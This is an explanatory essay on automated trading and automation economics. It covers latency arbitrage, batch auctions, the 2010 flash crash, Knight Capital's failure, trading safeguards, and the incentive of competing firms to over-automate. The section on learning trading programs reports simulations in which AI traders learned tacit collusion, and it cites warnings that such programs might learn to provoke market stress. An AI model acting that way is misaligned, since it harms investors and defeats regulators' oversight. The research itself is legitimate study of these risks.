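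That timing is only suggestive. Spreads can't fall below zero, so the early gains were always likely to be the largest. Exchanges also set a minimum step between prices, which limits how narrow a spread can get. A firm that builds a fast system to win races may also use it to offer investors better prices. Still, the London results are direct evidence that sniping raises costs. Investors could keep the benefits of automated trading under a different exchange design.

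### What happened to the traders

In the early 2000s, people still handled most financial trades on exchange floors, in trading pits and at bank desks. On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a trader called a specialist ran the market in each stock, with help from clerks. In the pits of the futures exchanges, traders shouted prices and signalled with their hands. At the banks, traders quoted prices to clients and took their orders by telephone.

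Competition between exchanges closed some of the pits. In early 1997, most trading in futures on German government bonds took place in a pit in London. By the end of 1998, nearly all of it had moved to a cheaper electronic exchange in Frankfurt. The London exchange then replaced its own pits with electronic trading. The change took much longer in Chicago. CME Group, which owns the city's main futures exchanges, closed most of its futures pits in 2015, when they handled only about 1% of its futures trading.

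*MIT Technology Review* reported in 2017 that Goldman Sachs's desk for trading US shares in New York had employed 600 traders in 2000 and had two left. Trading programs did the rest of the work, supported by 200 computer engineers. This is an extreme case, because large companies' shares are among the easiest things to trade automatically. Many corporate bonds trade rarely, so people still negotiate more of those deals.

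The new jobs were mostly for programmers, engineers who design chips and communication links, and researchers who look for patterns in prices. Exchanges also needed people to run their data centres. Trading firms and regulators needed staff to watch the programs and investigate suspicious orders. Aquilina and colleagues list skilled people among the investments firms make to compete on speed, and think this investment may be the most important.

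Few of these jobs suited a trader who had spent twenty years in a pit. Pit skills such as a loud voice, quick mental arithmetic and a feel for the crowd were of little use to a firm that wanted someone to program a chip. The Goldman figures show one new engineer for every three traders who left, but they cover a single desk and don't show where the traders went, so they aren't enough to tell whether trading as a whole lost jobs.

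Automation replaced traders because programs were cheaper and faster than people. The speed race that followed mostly created work for engineers, as firms tried to outpace each other. If Budish and colleagues are right that this work produces little for investors, some very skilled people are doing jobs that benefit their employers but not the economy, even though a count of new jobs would include those jobs as a gain.

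### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose replacing the continuous order book with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders over a short interval, such as one second, without showing them to other traders. At the end of the interval, it would find the price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer. All trades would happen at that price, and the order in which messages arrived within the interval wouldn't matter.

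This makes a small lead in speed much less valuable. Suppose one trader learns of news an amount of time *d* before another, and the exchange holds an auction every *t*. If the news comes early in the interval, both traders can change their orders before the auction. The lead matters only if the news comes so close to the auction that only the faster trader can react in time, which happens for a fraction *d*/*t* of the time. With an auction every second, a 3-millisecond lead matters 0.3% of the time. The usual winning margin in London, up to 10 microseconds, would matter no more than 0.001% of the time.

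In the few cases that remain, batching also makes traders compete on price instead of speed. Suppose a market maker is still offering to sell a share at $100.01 when it is now worth $100.10. In a continuous market, the first buyer gets it for $100.01 and makes 9 cents. In an auction, two fast traders who know the new value have to outbid each other. If one bids $100.05, the other can bid $100.06, and they continue until the price is about $100.10. Because everyone trades at the same price, the market maker also receives about $100.10 and loses almost nothing.

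Batching removes only the reward for reacting slightly faster to news that everyone has. A trader who has discovered something nobody else knows can still profit from it.

In return, investors would wait slightly longer to trade. With an auction every second, the average wait would be half a second, which hardly matters to a pension fund. Budish and colleagues expect many ordinary investors wouldn't notice. An auction every tenth of a second would cut the average wait to a twentieth of a second and still remove nearly all the value of a 10-microsecond lead. Programs would also have time to process the latest prices before sending new orders, and firms would have less reason to drop error checks to save time.

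The case for batching is weaker if only one exchange adopts it. If the same share trades continuously elsewhere, its price there may move during the auction interval, and traders who want an immediate deal can go to the other exchange. Someone who wants to buy a fund and sell a matching futures contract also takes a risk if the second trade happens half a second after the first. Introducing batching in related markets together would reduce these problems, but it is much harder to arrange.

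Taiwan has moved in the opposite direction. Its stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. It had used batch auctions for many years, most recently about every five seconds, which shows that a large stock market can work with them. A simple comparison of spreads before and after the switch reveals little about the effect of continuous trading, because the switch came during the worst weeks of the pandemic's market turmoil, when spreads widened around the world. Five seconds is also longer than the interval Budish and colleagues propose, so even a clean result wouldn't settle whether an auction every tenth of a second works better than continuous trading.

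### Speed bumps

A less drastic change is to add a short delay, called a speed bump. If the exchange delays every message equally, the result of a race doesn't change, because the cancellation and the sniper's order are held back by the same amount.

The US exchange IEX avoids this problem by delaying traders' messages but not its own price updates. Traders' messages pass through a coil of fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds. Meanwhile, IEX immediately updates the orders that some investors have set to follow the wider market's price. By the time a sniper's order gets through the coil, the old price has usually gone. This protects the orders that IEX adjusts, but not a market maker that has to send its own cancellation through the coil.

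Other exchanges have proposed delaying only orders that accept an existing price, while letting cancellations through at once. A delay of a few milliseconds would give the market maker time to withdraw an old offer before anyone could snipe it. The market maker would no longer need the fastest equipment and could charge a narrower spread.

The objection is that if the market moved slightly during the delay, a market maker could also withdraw an offer that an ordinary investor was trying to accept. Batch auctions avoid this by treating everyone's messages the same way.

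Regulators have disagreed about these one-sided delays. In 2019 the US futures regulator let ICE Futures introduce one for gold and silver contracts. In 2020 the SEC, which regulates US share trading, rejected a similar proposal from the exchange Cboe EDGA because the exchange had not shown that it would treat traders fairly. Aquilina and colleagues reported in 2021 that regulators still did not broadly agree on what to do.

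### Why exchanges resist a redesign

If batch auctions would save investors money, an exchange that adopted them should attract more trading. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) examines why this hasn't happened. It argues that US stock exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they make little money from them. Exchanges make much more by selling speed, through fast data feeds and space for traders' computers in their buildings. A fast trading firm has to buy these from every exchange where it wants to race, because it can't get one exchange's fastest data from another.

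An exchange that introduced batch auctions would make its speed products less valuable. It might gain enough trading at first to make up for the loss. But if the auctions succeeded, rival exchanges could copy them. Competition would push down the fees for trading in auctions, too, and all the exchanges would have lost most of their income from speed. An exchange that expects this has little reason to go first, even if investors would gain more than the exchanges lost.

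This is a theory about exchanges' incentives, and other obstacles may also matter. A new design needs regulators' approval, and traders have to rewrite their software. Budish and colleagues note that a UK government review of computer trading dismissed frequent batching as "unrealistic and draconian" without much explanation. The firms that win most of the races also have good reason to oppose it, since they have already paid for equipment that would lose most of its value.

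A regulator could require every exchange to change at once, so that none had to go first. Traders then couldn't move to a continuous market in the same country, though they could still move to one abroad. But the regulator would be imposing an almost untested design on markets that already work quite well for small investors, to save about half a basis point per trade. A trial on a limited group of shares, chosen at random and covering every exchange where they trade, would do less harm if the design failed. It would also provide the clean comparison that Taiwan's switch didn't.

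## How automated trading failed, and the controls that followed

Latency arbitrage costs investors a little on each trade, but automated trading has also failed suddenly and expensively. US regulators reconstructed two of these failures almost second by second. On 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US trading firms, lost $460 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software. The 2010 crash is harder to explain, because most of the programs involved were working as their owners intended.

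### The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. These contracts, called E-minis, trade only on CME's electronic exchange. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and share regulators, describes what happened next.

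The company set its program to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or speed. This rule is reasonable on an ordinary day, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken the company more than five hours using some manual orders and programs that took account of price and time.

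High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They rarely hold a position for long, so they soon tried to sell what they had bought, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

This trading made the market look busier than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors want to buy 1,000 contracts a minute and total volume is 10,000. The program sells 900 a minute, and investors can buy them all. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600 a minute, but investors still want only 1,000.

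The price of the E-mini fell by about 3% in four minutes. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME's computers then paused trading for five seconds.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains how this automatic stop works. Many traders leave standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. CME's software suspends trading if it finds that a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about half a percent at the time. Traders can still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then restarts trading with a single batch auction. On 6 May, more buyers arrived during the five-second pause, and the price stabilised and began to rise.

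The pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had set their own programs to stop when prices moved too far too fast, so staff could check whether the data were right. Each firm had good reason to stop, but when many stopped at once, few buyers were left. Some sell orders then matched offers to buy at a penny, which market makers had entered only to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:08.

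### What fast traders contributed

Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified every account trading the E-mini on 6 May and the three days before it. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and called the most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. The two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company was selling, so they could buy and resell contracts but couldn't absorb the sale.

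High Frequency Traders tended to buy just before prices rose, which is consistent with faster traders sniping old prices. This pattern did not change when prices fell on 6 May, but the Market Makers' pattern did. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, the four researchers conclude that high-frequency traders are not simply an electronic version of traditional market makers.

Kirilenko and colleagues have described the fast traders' responsibility for the crash differently over the years. In a May 2011 draft, they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In May 2014, they wrote that the traders contributed to it by "demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". In the abstract of the 2017 version, they said only that the traders' trading pattern did not change. These statements are compatible, because behaviour that does little harm on a normal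 day can do a lot when somebody is selling $4 billion of contracts. But someone who reads only the 2017 version could easily conclude that fast traders had no part in the crash, which the findings don't support.

The importance of the large sale is also disputed. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) says the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading and less than 9% of trading during the sale. CME, which had an interest in defending its market, said its systems had worked properly. Its percentages are a poor measure of the pressure on prices, because total volume included contracts that fast traders were buying from and selling to each other. The sale was still the largest change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

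The market-data company Nanex argued that the fund company's program never sent orders that accepted an existing price, so it wouldn't have chased the price down. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders did accept an existing price. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggested that the usual link between the price of the futures and the price of the fund tracking the same index may have broken down, which would have left the futures market without some of its normal buyers.

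In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the same market. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing, which makes other traders think many people want to sell. Sarao later pleaded guilty. The CFTC said his orders contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. But he had done the same on many days without a crash, so the orders can't be the whole explanation.

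People also stop buying during a panic. On 19 October 1987, when people still handled most trades, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6% in a day, although computerised selling contributed to the fall. In 2010 the index was down about 9% at its lowest point and regained most of the sudden drop within 20 minutes. Automation seems to have sped up both the crash and the recovery. Investors whose standing orders sold at the bottom did not benefit from the recovery.

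### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how SMARS failed. It is a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders after it had filled the customer's order.

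In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange for orders from small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS, and nobody checked the work.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began e-mailing staff the error message "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

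When trading began, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders with the old code and kept sending new orders for each one after it had been filled. In 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight's staff tried to repair SMARS while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so those servers also started running Power Peg.

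Knight's managers saw the unwanted shares accumulating when the market opened. They were supervising the system as humans on the loop, but their monitoring software gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits they were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The shares were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to any system that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within about a second. An automatic stop at that limit would have kept the failure too small for anyone outside the firm to notice.

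The mistake also affected other investors. Knight's orders made up more than half of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%. Some people who traded those stocks got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. Knight survived only because a group of investors put in about $400 million, and it merged with a rival the next year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, a small amount compared with its loss.

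### Was Knight in a hurry?

The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July 2012, 29 days before it started on 1 August. Knight began installing its new code on 27 July. Twenty-nine days is a short time to change software that sends orders to every major US exchange, but the exchange had proposed the programme in the autumn of 2011, so Knight had months of warning that it might need to make the change.

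The SEC blamed Knight's missing checks and didn't mention haste. Two of the faults dated from 2003, when Knight left the unused code in place, and 2005, when it moved the counter without testing it. Knight also installed the new code in stages over several days, as a careful firm would. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, and a second technician could probably have done one in minutes.

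Knight had a warning the previous October, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Competition may still have mattered if it led Knight to put its engineers on new features rather than old code. That is a reasonable guess about any trading firm, but the SEC's findings don't provide evidence for it.

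### Why a speed race discourages checking

Budish and colleagues point out that checking for errors takes time. Winners in London are usually only 5 to 10 microseconds ahead, so a check that adds 10 microseconds could make a firm lose many races it would otherwise have won.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm earns $50,000 a day from races and that adding a check would make it lose a third of those races. Over 250 trading days, the check would cost about $4.2 million a year. A check that prevents a loss as large as Knight's would pay for itself only if such a loss would otherwise happen more than once in 110 years. Many managers would guess that such losses are rarer than that, and they would also leave out the harm to other investors.

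There is a strong argument for a rule requiring every firm to run the same check. No firm would fall behind its competitors, and the check would use only some computing power and add a delay that hardly matters to investors.

Firms skipped checks to gain speed. Before 2010, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, bypassing the broker's controls. The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that this "naked access" accounted for 38% of US share trading. The SEC effectively banned it in November 2010.

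Speed made Knight's mistake much more expensive, but Knight is a weaker example of the trade-off between speed and safety because most of the precautions it lacked would not have slowed its trading. A last check on each order leaving SMARS would have added some delay, but reading the e-mails, having a second technician look at the eighth server and connecting the $2 million limit to an alarm would not have delayed any trades.

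### Limits before an order leaves the firm

The rule that ended naked access requires brokers to block orders that are obviously wrong, repeated by mistake or too large for the firm's capital, so it addresses failures like Knight's before the orders reach the market. The rule had been fully in force for eight months when Knight failed, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. When the SEC announced the penalty, it said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component of their systems malfunctioned.

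A limit is also weak if people can click past it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed a number into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a warning without having to read all of it, and the rest of the order went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million. The controls were useful because they blocked part of the order, but an absolute ceiling would have rejected all of it.

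These checks add a small delay and sometimes stop a legitimate trade. Firms have reduced the delay by running simple checks on the same specialised chips that run their trading rules.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Firms' own limits on trading can't stop a crash if every order is within those limits. Within weeks of the 2010 crash, the SEC was working with exchanges on rules to pause trading in individual shares whose prices moved too far. The first version, from June 2010, paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, and that trade still went through.

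Since 2013 exchanges have instead used price bands, which block any trade too far from the average price of the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands would have prevented the penny trades of 2010. They would have done less to stop Knight, which moved many prices by less than the bands allow and lost money mostly because it made so many trades.

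The bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply at the opening. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders couldn't work out what a fund was worth when some of the shares it held weren't trading. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of the shares they held. The pauses prevented trades at absurd prices but also kept away buyers who would normally have corrected the funds' prices. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

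Safety systems can also fail. In June 2024 a problem with the published price bands triggered trading pauses in dozens of stocks, and one class of Berkshire Hathaway shares briefly appeared to have lost more than 99% of its value. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the affected trades.

A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares when the whole market falls far enough. US exchanges already had one in 2010, but at the hour of that year's flash crash, only a 20% fall would have triggered it. Since 2013, trading has stopped for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except near the end of the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading restarted in an orderly way each time, though nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

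Investors who need to sell can't do so during a halt, and those who fear one may sell sooner. In January 2016, China introduced halts that took effect when the market fell 5% and 7%. After the first halt on 7 January, investors rushed to sell before the second, which closed the market for the day after less than half an hour of trading. China suspended the system that evening. Its two limits were much closer together than the American ones, which gave investors a strong reason to rush. The episode is therefore better evidence against badly chosen limits than against halts in general.

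### Kill switches and testing duties

A kill switch cancels all of a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. EU rules have required one for automated trading since January 2018. It addresses the second part of Knight's failure, when staff knew something was wrong but had no instructions on when to disconnect SMARS. Assuming the loss grew at a constant rate, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

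Researchers can't easily judge how well kill switches work, because a firm that uses one in time has no reason to announce it. A kill switch can also leave a firm halfway through a pair of trades, having bought shares but not yet sold the futures that protect it against a fall. If many market makers use theirs at once, buyers disappear, as they did in 2010. A manager who fears an expensive false alarm may hesitate to use the switch. Knight already had automatic shutdowns triggered by profits and losses for some of one trading group's strategies, but none for SMARS.

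EU rules also require firms to test trading programs before using them and to review them every year. In the United States, SEC rules adopted in 2014 require exchanges and other central systems to test their software, but the rules don't cover most trading firms. The CFTC proposed testing requirements for futures traders in 2015. Firms objected, especially to a provision that would have given officials easier access to their source code, and in 2020 the CFTC dropped the plan in favour of general principles for exchanges.

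Testing would probably have caught Power Peg's missing counter. But it takes engineers' time and delays improvements, including those to safety. It is also much better at finding a fault in one program than at finding a problem that many programs create together. The fund company's selling program in 2010, for example, would have passed an ordinary test because it worked as intended.

### Trading programs that learn

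The programs in both failures followed rules that people had written. A learning program changes its own rules based on what has earned money, so its owner may not know in advance what it will do. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of the UK financial firms surveyed used some form of AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The evidence on learning traders therefore comes mostly from simulations.

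In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated several trading programs, each with some information about a share's true value. If they all trade heavily on it, the price quickly reflects that information and little profit is left. If they all trade cautiously, they share a larger profit, but each could earn more by trading heavily while the others remain cautious. The programs learned to trade cautiously, a pattern economists call tacit collusion, although nobody told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

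The trading programs learned to hold back in two ways. When prices clearly showed what other programs were doing, the programs learned to respond to an aggressive trade by trading aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable to stop holding back. When prices were noisy, the cause was a shared flaw in how the programs learned. A program that traded heavily and lost money through bad luck tended to abandon heavy trading and never discover that it was usually profitable. Because the programs shared this flaw, they all became too cautious and all made more money as a result.

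The second way worries regulators more because it requires no sophistication. Competition law mostly forbids agreements, and the programs collude without making one. But the simulated markets contained only a few simple learning programs, whereas a real market might attract a newcomer who trades more aggressively and takes their profits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tacit collusion can happen, but not of how often it does.

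Regulators also worry that similar programs will react alike. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on the same few models or data could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. The committee added that a program might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

Experiments give mixed support to the idea that language models would trade alike. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, had models trade with each other in a simulated share market. The models consistently followed the strategies in their instructions, so similar instructions could produce similar trades across many firms. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used language models to repeat laboratory studies of herding, in which people copy earlier traders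 and ignore their own information. The models copied others less than people do, though they copied more when the researchers told them to maximise profit.

Both results can be true. Language models may be less likely than people to imitate each other and still make the same mistake because they have the same training. Price bands and halts would work against either kind of crash, since they respond to price moves whatever caused them. They wouldn't help against tacit collusion, which can leave prices looking stable.

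### How far the comparison with other workplaces goes

Knight's managers saw the unwanted shares within minutes, while a retailer may never discover that its AI system refused refunds to honest customers. But a refund system makes a few hundred decisions a day rather than 1,500 a second, so a person who notices a fault has much more time to stop it. An office is therefore more likely to suffer a long, unnoticed run of bad decisions than a sudden disaster, unless its system can make large payments.

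Trades also pass through exchanges, which can apply the same limit to everyone and pause the whole market. Retail has no equivalent body between businesses and their customers. A bank could cap a retailer's payments, and the company that supplies an AI model could cut off a malfunctioning system, but neither sees why the retailer issued each refund. A supplier that switched off a faulty model would also stop the work of every business using it, and many of those businesses might have no staff left to take over.

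Exchanges can cancel some trades. In 2010 they cancelled those furthest from normal prices, but after Knight's failure they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to bear most of its loss. Office mistakes vary even more in how easily they can be reversed. A retailer can pay a customer it wrongly refused, but it will struggle to recover money from a fraudster, and a company can't take back a confidential file that its system has emailed to a stranger.

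Most offices are also under less pressure to remove people. A retailer that takes an extra hour over a large refund will probably keep the customer, so it can have a clerk approve its riskiest payments. It can also connect its spending limits directly to the payment software, as Knight failed to do, without losing business to a faster rival.

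## How competitors' choices push a firm to automate more

A retailer that keeps its refund clerks may lose customers to a cheaper rival, even if it is safe from a faster one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two similar retailers each ship 2 million orders a year, earn $1 on each order, and handle 200,000 refund claims, or one for every ten orders. One retailer automates its refund office, saves $800,000 a year, and cuts its prices by 40 cents an order.

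The other shop can keep its prices and lose customers, or match the cut and see its profit fall from $2 million to $1.2 million. If it then automates too, its profit returns to $2 million. Both shops then earn the same profit as at the start, customers pay 40 cents less per order, and the clerks have lost their jobs.

The rival's price cut removes the profit that allowed the second shop to keep its clerks by choice. A shop that earned only 30 cents an order would lose money on every sale if it matched the price without automating. The price cut doesn't increase the savings from automation. If the second shop has already lost a tenth of its orders, automating saves it only $708,000, because the same set-up cost is spread over fewer claims. The rival could also leave its prices alone and spend the $800,000 on advertising or faster delivery, which would draw customers away more slowly.

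Factory robots provide some evidence for this mechanism. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters became more productive and hired more people, but their competitors lost enough jobs that robot adoption was associated with lower employment overall. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, found a similar pattern in Spain, where adopters' output rose by 20–25% within four years while firms without robots shed jobs. Firms that buy robots may have been better managed to begin with, which would explain part of the difference. An office system is easier to copy than a robotic production line, so the first retailer to automate may not stay ahead for long.

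### Investors and imitation

Investors can add to the pressure by rewarding quick savings. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed about 400 financial executives, and most said they would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing the quarter's earnings forecast. Such executives might prefer layoffs, which cut costs within months, to the slow, expensive work of integrating an AI system properly. The survey is old and isn't about AI, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that investors have caused firms to replace staff.

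Investors' expectations also affect the companies that sell AI. According to *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an opinion piece in Truthdig, Anthropic's filing before its stock market listing implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, a figure based largely on what knowledge workers earn. A company that has to justify such a figure has a strong reason to market its systems as replacements for staff.

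Managers also copy each other when they can't tell what works. Haunschild and Miner (1997) found that companies choosing investment banks to advise on acquisitions tended to pick the banks many others had used, especially when the value of the acquisition was uncertain. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. IBM sells AI services, but this finding hardly makes them look good.

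Copying a rival's decision to automate can be sensible, since the rival may know something the firm doesn't. But the number of adopters is misleading when most of them are copying too. If two retailers automate on a hunch and eight more follow them, the next retailer sees ten adopters, even though only two made the decision independently. A manager may follow anyway, because a mistake the whole industry made is easier to explain to the board than one the firm made alone.

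### How all the firms can automate too much

In the example of the two shops, customers gained from the price cut. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a case where the firms lose, because the workers they replace are also customers.

The refund clerk earns $3.33 for each claim. If the retailer automates the claim and the clerk recovers 30% of that pay through other work or benefits, the clerk has $2.33 less to spend. If the retailer gets 1% of its clerks' spending, it saves $4 and loses about 2 cents in sales, while other businesses lose the rest of the clerk's reduced spending. When those businesses automate, the retailer loses some of their workers' spending too.

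The model has *N* identical firms, each with the same number of tasks and one worker per task. Automation doesn't change how much they produce. As in the earlier calculation for a single retailer, *s* is the saving from automating a task and *k* sets how quickly integration costs rise. The new quantity is *l*, the total spending the firms lose for each automated task. It equals the worker's lost pay minus any new income, multiplied by the share of income that workers spend on these firms' products.

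The firms divide customers' spending equally. If a firm automates a share *x* of its tasks and the average share across all the firms is *X*, its profit per task changes by

*sx* − *kx*²/2 − *lX*.

Automating one more task saves *s* and costs *kx* to integrate. It also reduces the firms' combined sales by *l*, but the firm that automates loses only its own part, *l*/*N*. It therefore keeps going until *s* − *l*/*N* − *kx* = 0, which gives

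*x* = (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms made the decision together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole of *l* and stop at

*x* = (*s* − *l*)/*k*.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with a wage of 1 and an AI cost of 0.30, so automating a task saves *s* = 0.70. Workers recover 30% of lost pay and spend half their income on the firms' products, so each automated task reduces the firms' total sales by *l* = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With seven firms and *k* = 1, the firm that automates the task bears only 0.05 of that loss, so each firm automates 65% of its tasks. The best share for all seven together is 35%. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from industry data.

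| Change in a firm's profit per task, compared with no automation | Other six automate 35% | Other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| Firm automates 65% | 0.106 | 0.016 |

Automating 65% of tasks pays a firm better whether the others automate 35% or 65%, so it is a dominant strategy, as buying faster equipment was in the trading race. All seven firms would be better off if they all stopped at 35%, which gives each of them 0.061 instead of 0.016. But a firm that stops at 35% alone ends up worse off than if no firm had automated. Workers lose much more than the firms do. Their total income, including what they recover after losing a job, falls by 24.5% if the firms automate 35% of tasks and by 45.5% if they automate 65%.

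An agreement among some of the firms helps only a little. If four of the seven agree to do what is best for their group, they automate 50% of their tasks and each earns 0.028. The three outsiders stay at 65% and each earns 0.046, because they benefit from the others' restraint without giving up any savings. Each member would therefore rather be an outsider. Firms also can't easily see how much of a rival's work is automated, so they couldn't tell who was breaking the agreement.

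More competition makes the problem worse. A single firm would bear the whole loss of sales, so it would stop automating at 35%. Two firms would each automate 52.5%. As the number of firms grows, the share approaches 70%, where automation adds nothing to anyone's profit.

Automation can even leave the firms worse off. Suppose the AI costs 0.70 per task instead of 0.30, so that it saves only 0.30. That is less than the 0.35 of lost spending, so the firms together would do best not to automate anything. Each firm still automates 25% of its tasks and ends up 0.044 worse off per task.

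An AI system that produces more than the worker it replaces widens the gap too. Each firm then automates further to take sales from its rivals, but when they all do, no firm's share of the market grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of the loss leaves out the benefit to customers, who get more goods for their money in this case.

### Why a basic income leaves the choice unchanged

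A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they have lost a job. If it raises each firm's sales by 0.10 per task, every number in the table goes up by 0.10. People have more to live on, but automating 65% still pays better in both columns, so no firm has a reason to replace fewer workers.

A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the government takes a quarter of the profit from every choice, the most profitable choice before the tax is also the most profitable after it.

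Both results depend on how the government designs the policy. A payment only to people who have lost their jobs, such as wage insurance, replaces some of the missing spending. If workers recovered 50% of their lost pay instead of 30%, *l* would fall to 0.25, and the gap between how much the firms automate and how much would suit them all would shrink from 30 percentage points to 21. The result for profit taxes also depends on firms being able to deduct AI costs as easily as wages. If they could deduct wages at once but had to spread the cost of software over several years, a higher profit tax would discourage automation.

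A basic income can also be the right tool. If AI became much easier to integrate, so that *k* fell from 1 to 0.3, the firms would automate everything whether they decided separately or together. A tax designed to bring them back to their joint optimum would then have nothing to correct, but workers would still have lost 70% of their income. The remaining problem would be who gets the money, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a profit tax in this case.

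### A tax on each automated task

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour an automation tax, which charges a firm the sales its rivals lose from each task it automates. The firm already loses *l*/*N* itself, so the tax is *l*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.30 in the example. After the tax and its own lost sales, the firm saves 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.35, so it stops automating at 35% of its tasks.

Who benefits from the tax depends on where the revenue goes. The tax raises 0.105 per task, counting all tasks. Without it, the firms earn 0.016. If the government returns the revenue to them in equal payments, regardless of how much each has automated, they earn 0.061. If all the revenue leaves the industry, they lose 0.044. If it goes to households that spend half of it on the firms' products, the firms earn about 0.009. So the firms gain from the tax only if they get most of the money back, although the people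 who lost their jobs have a better claim to it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending some of the tax revenue on retraining. If that helped workers find better-paid jobs, *l* would fall and so would the tax. They simply assume in their model that retraining can do this.

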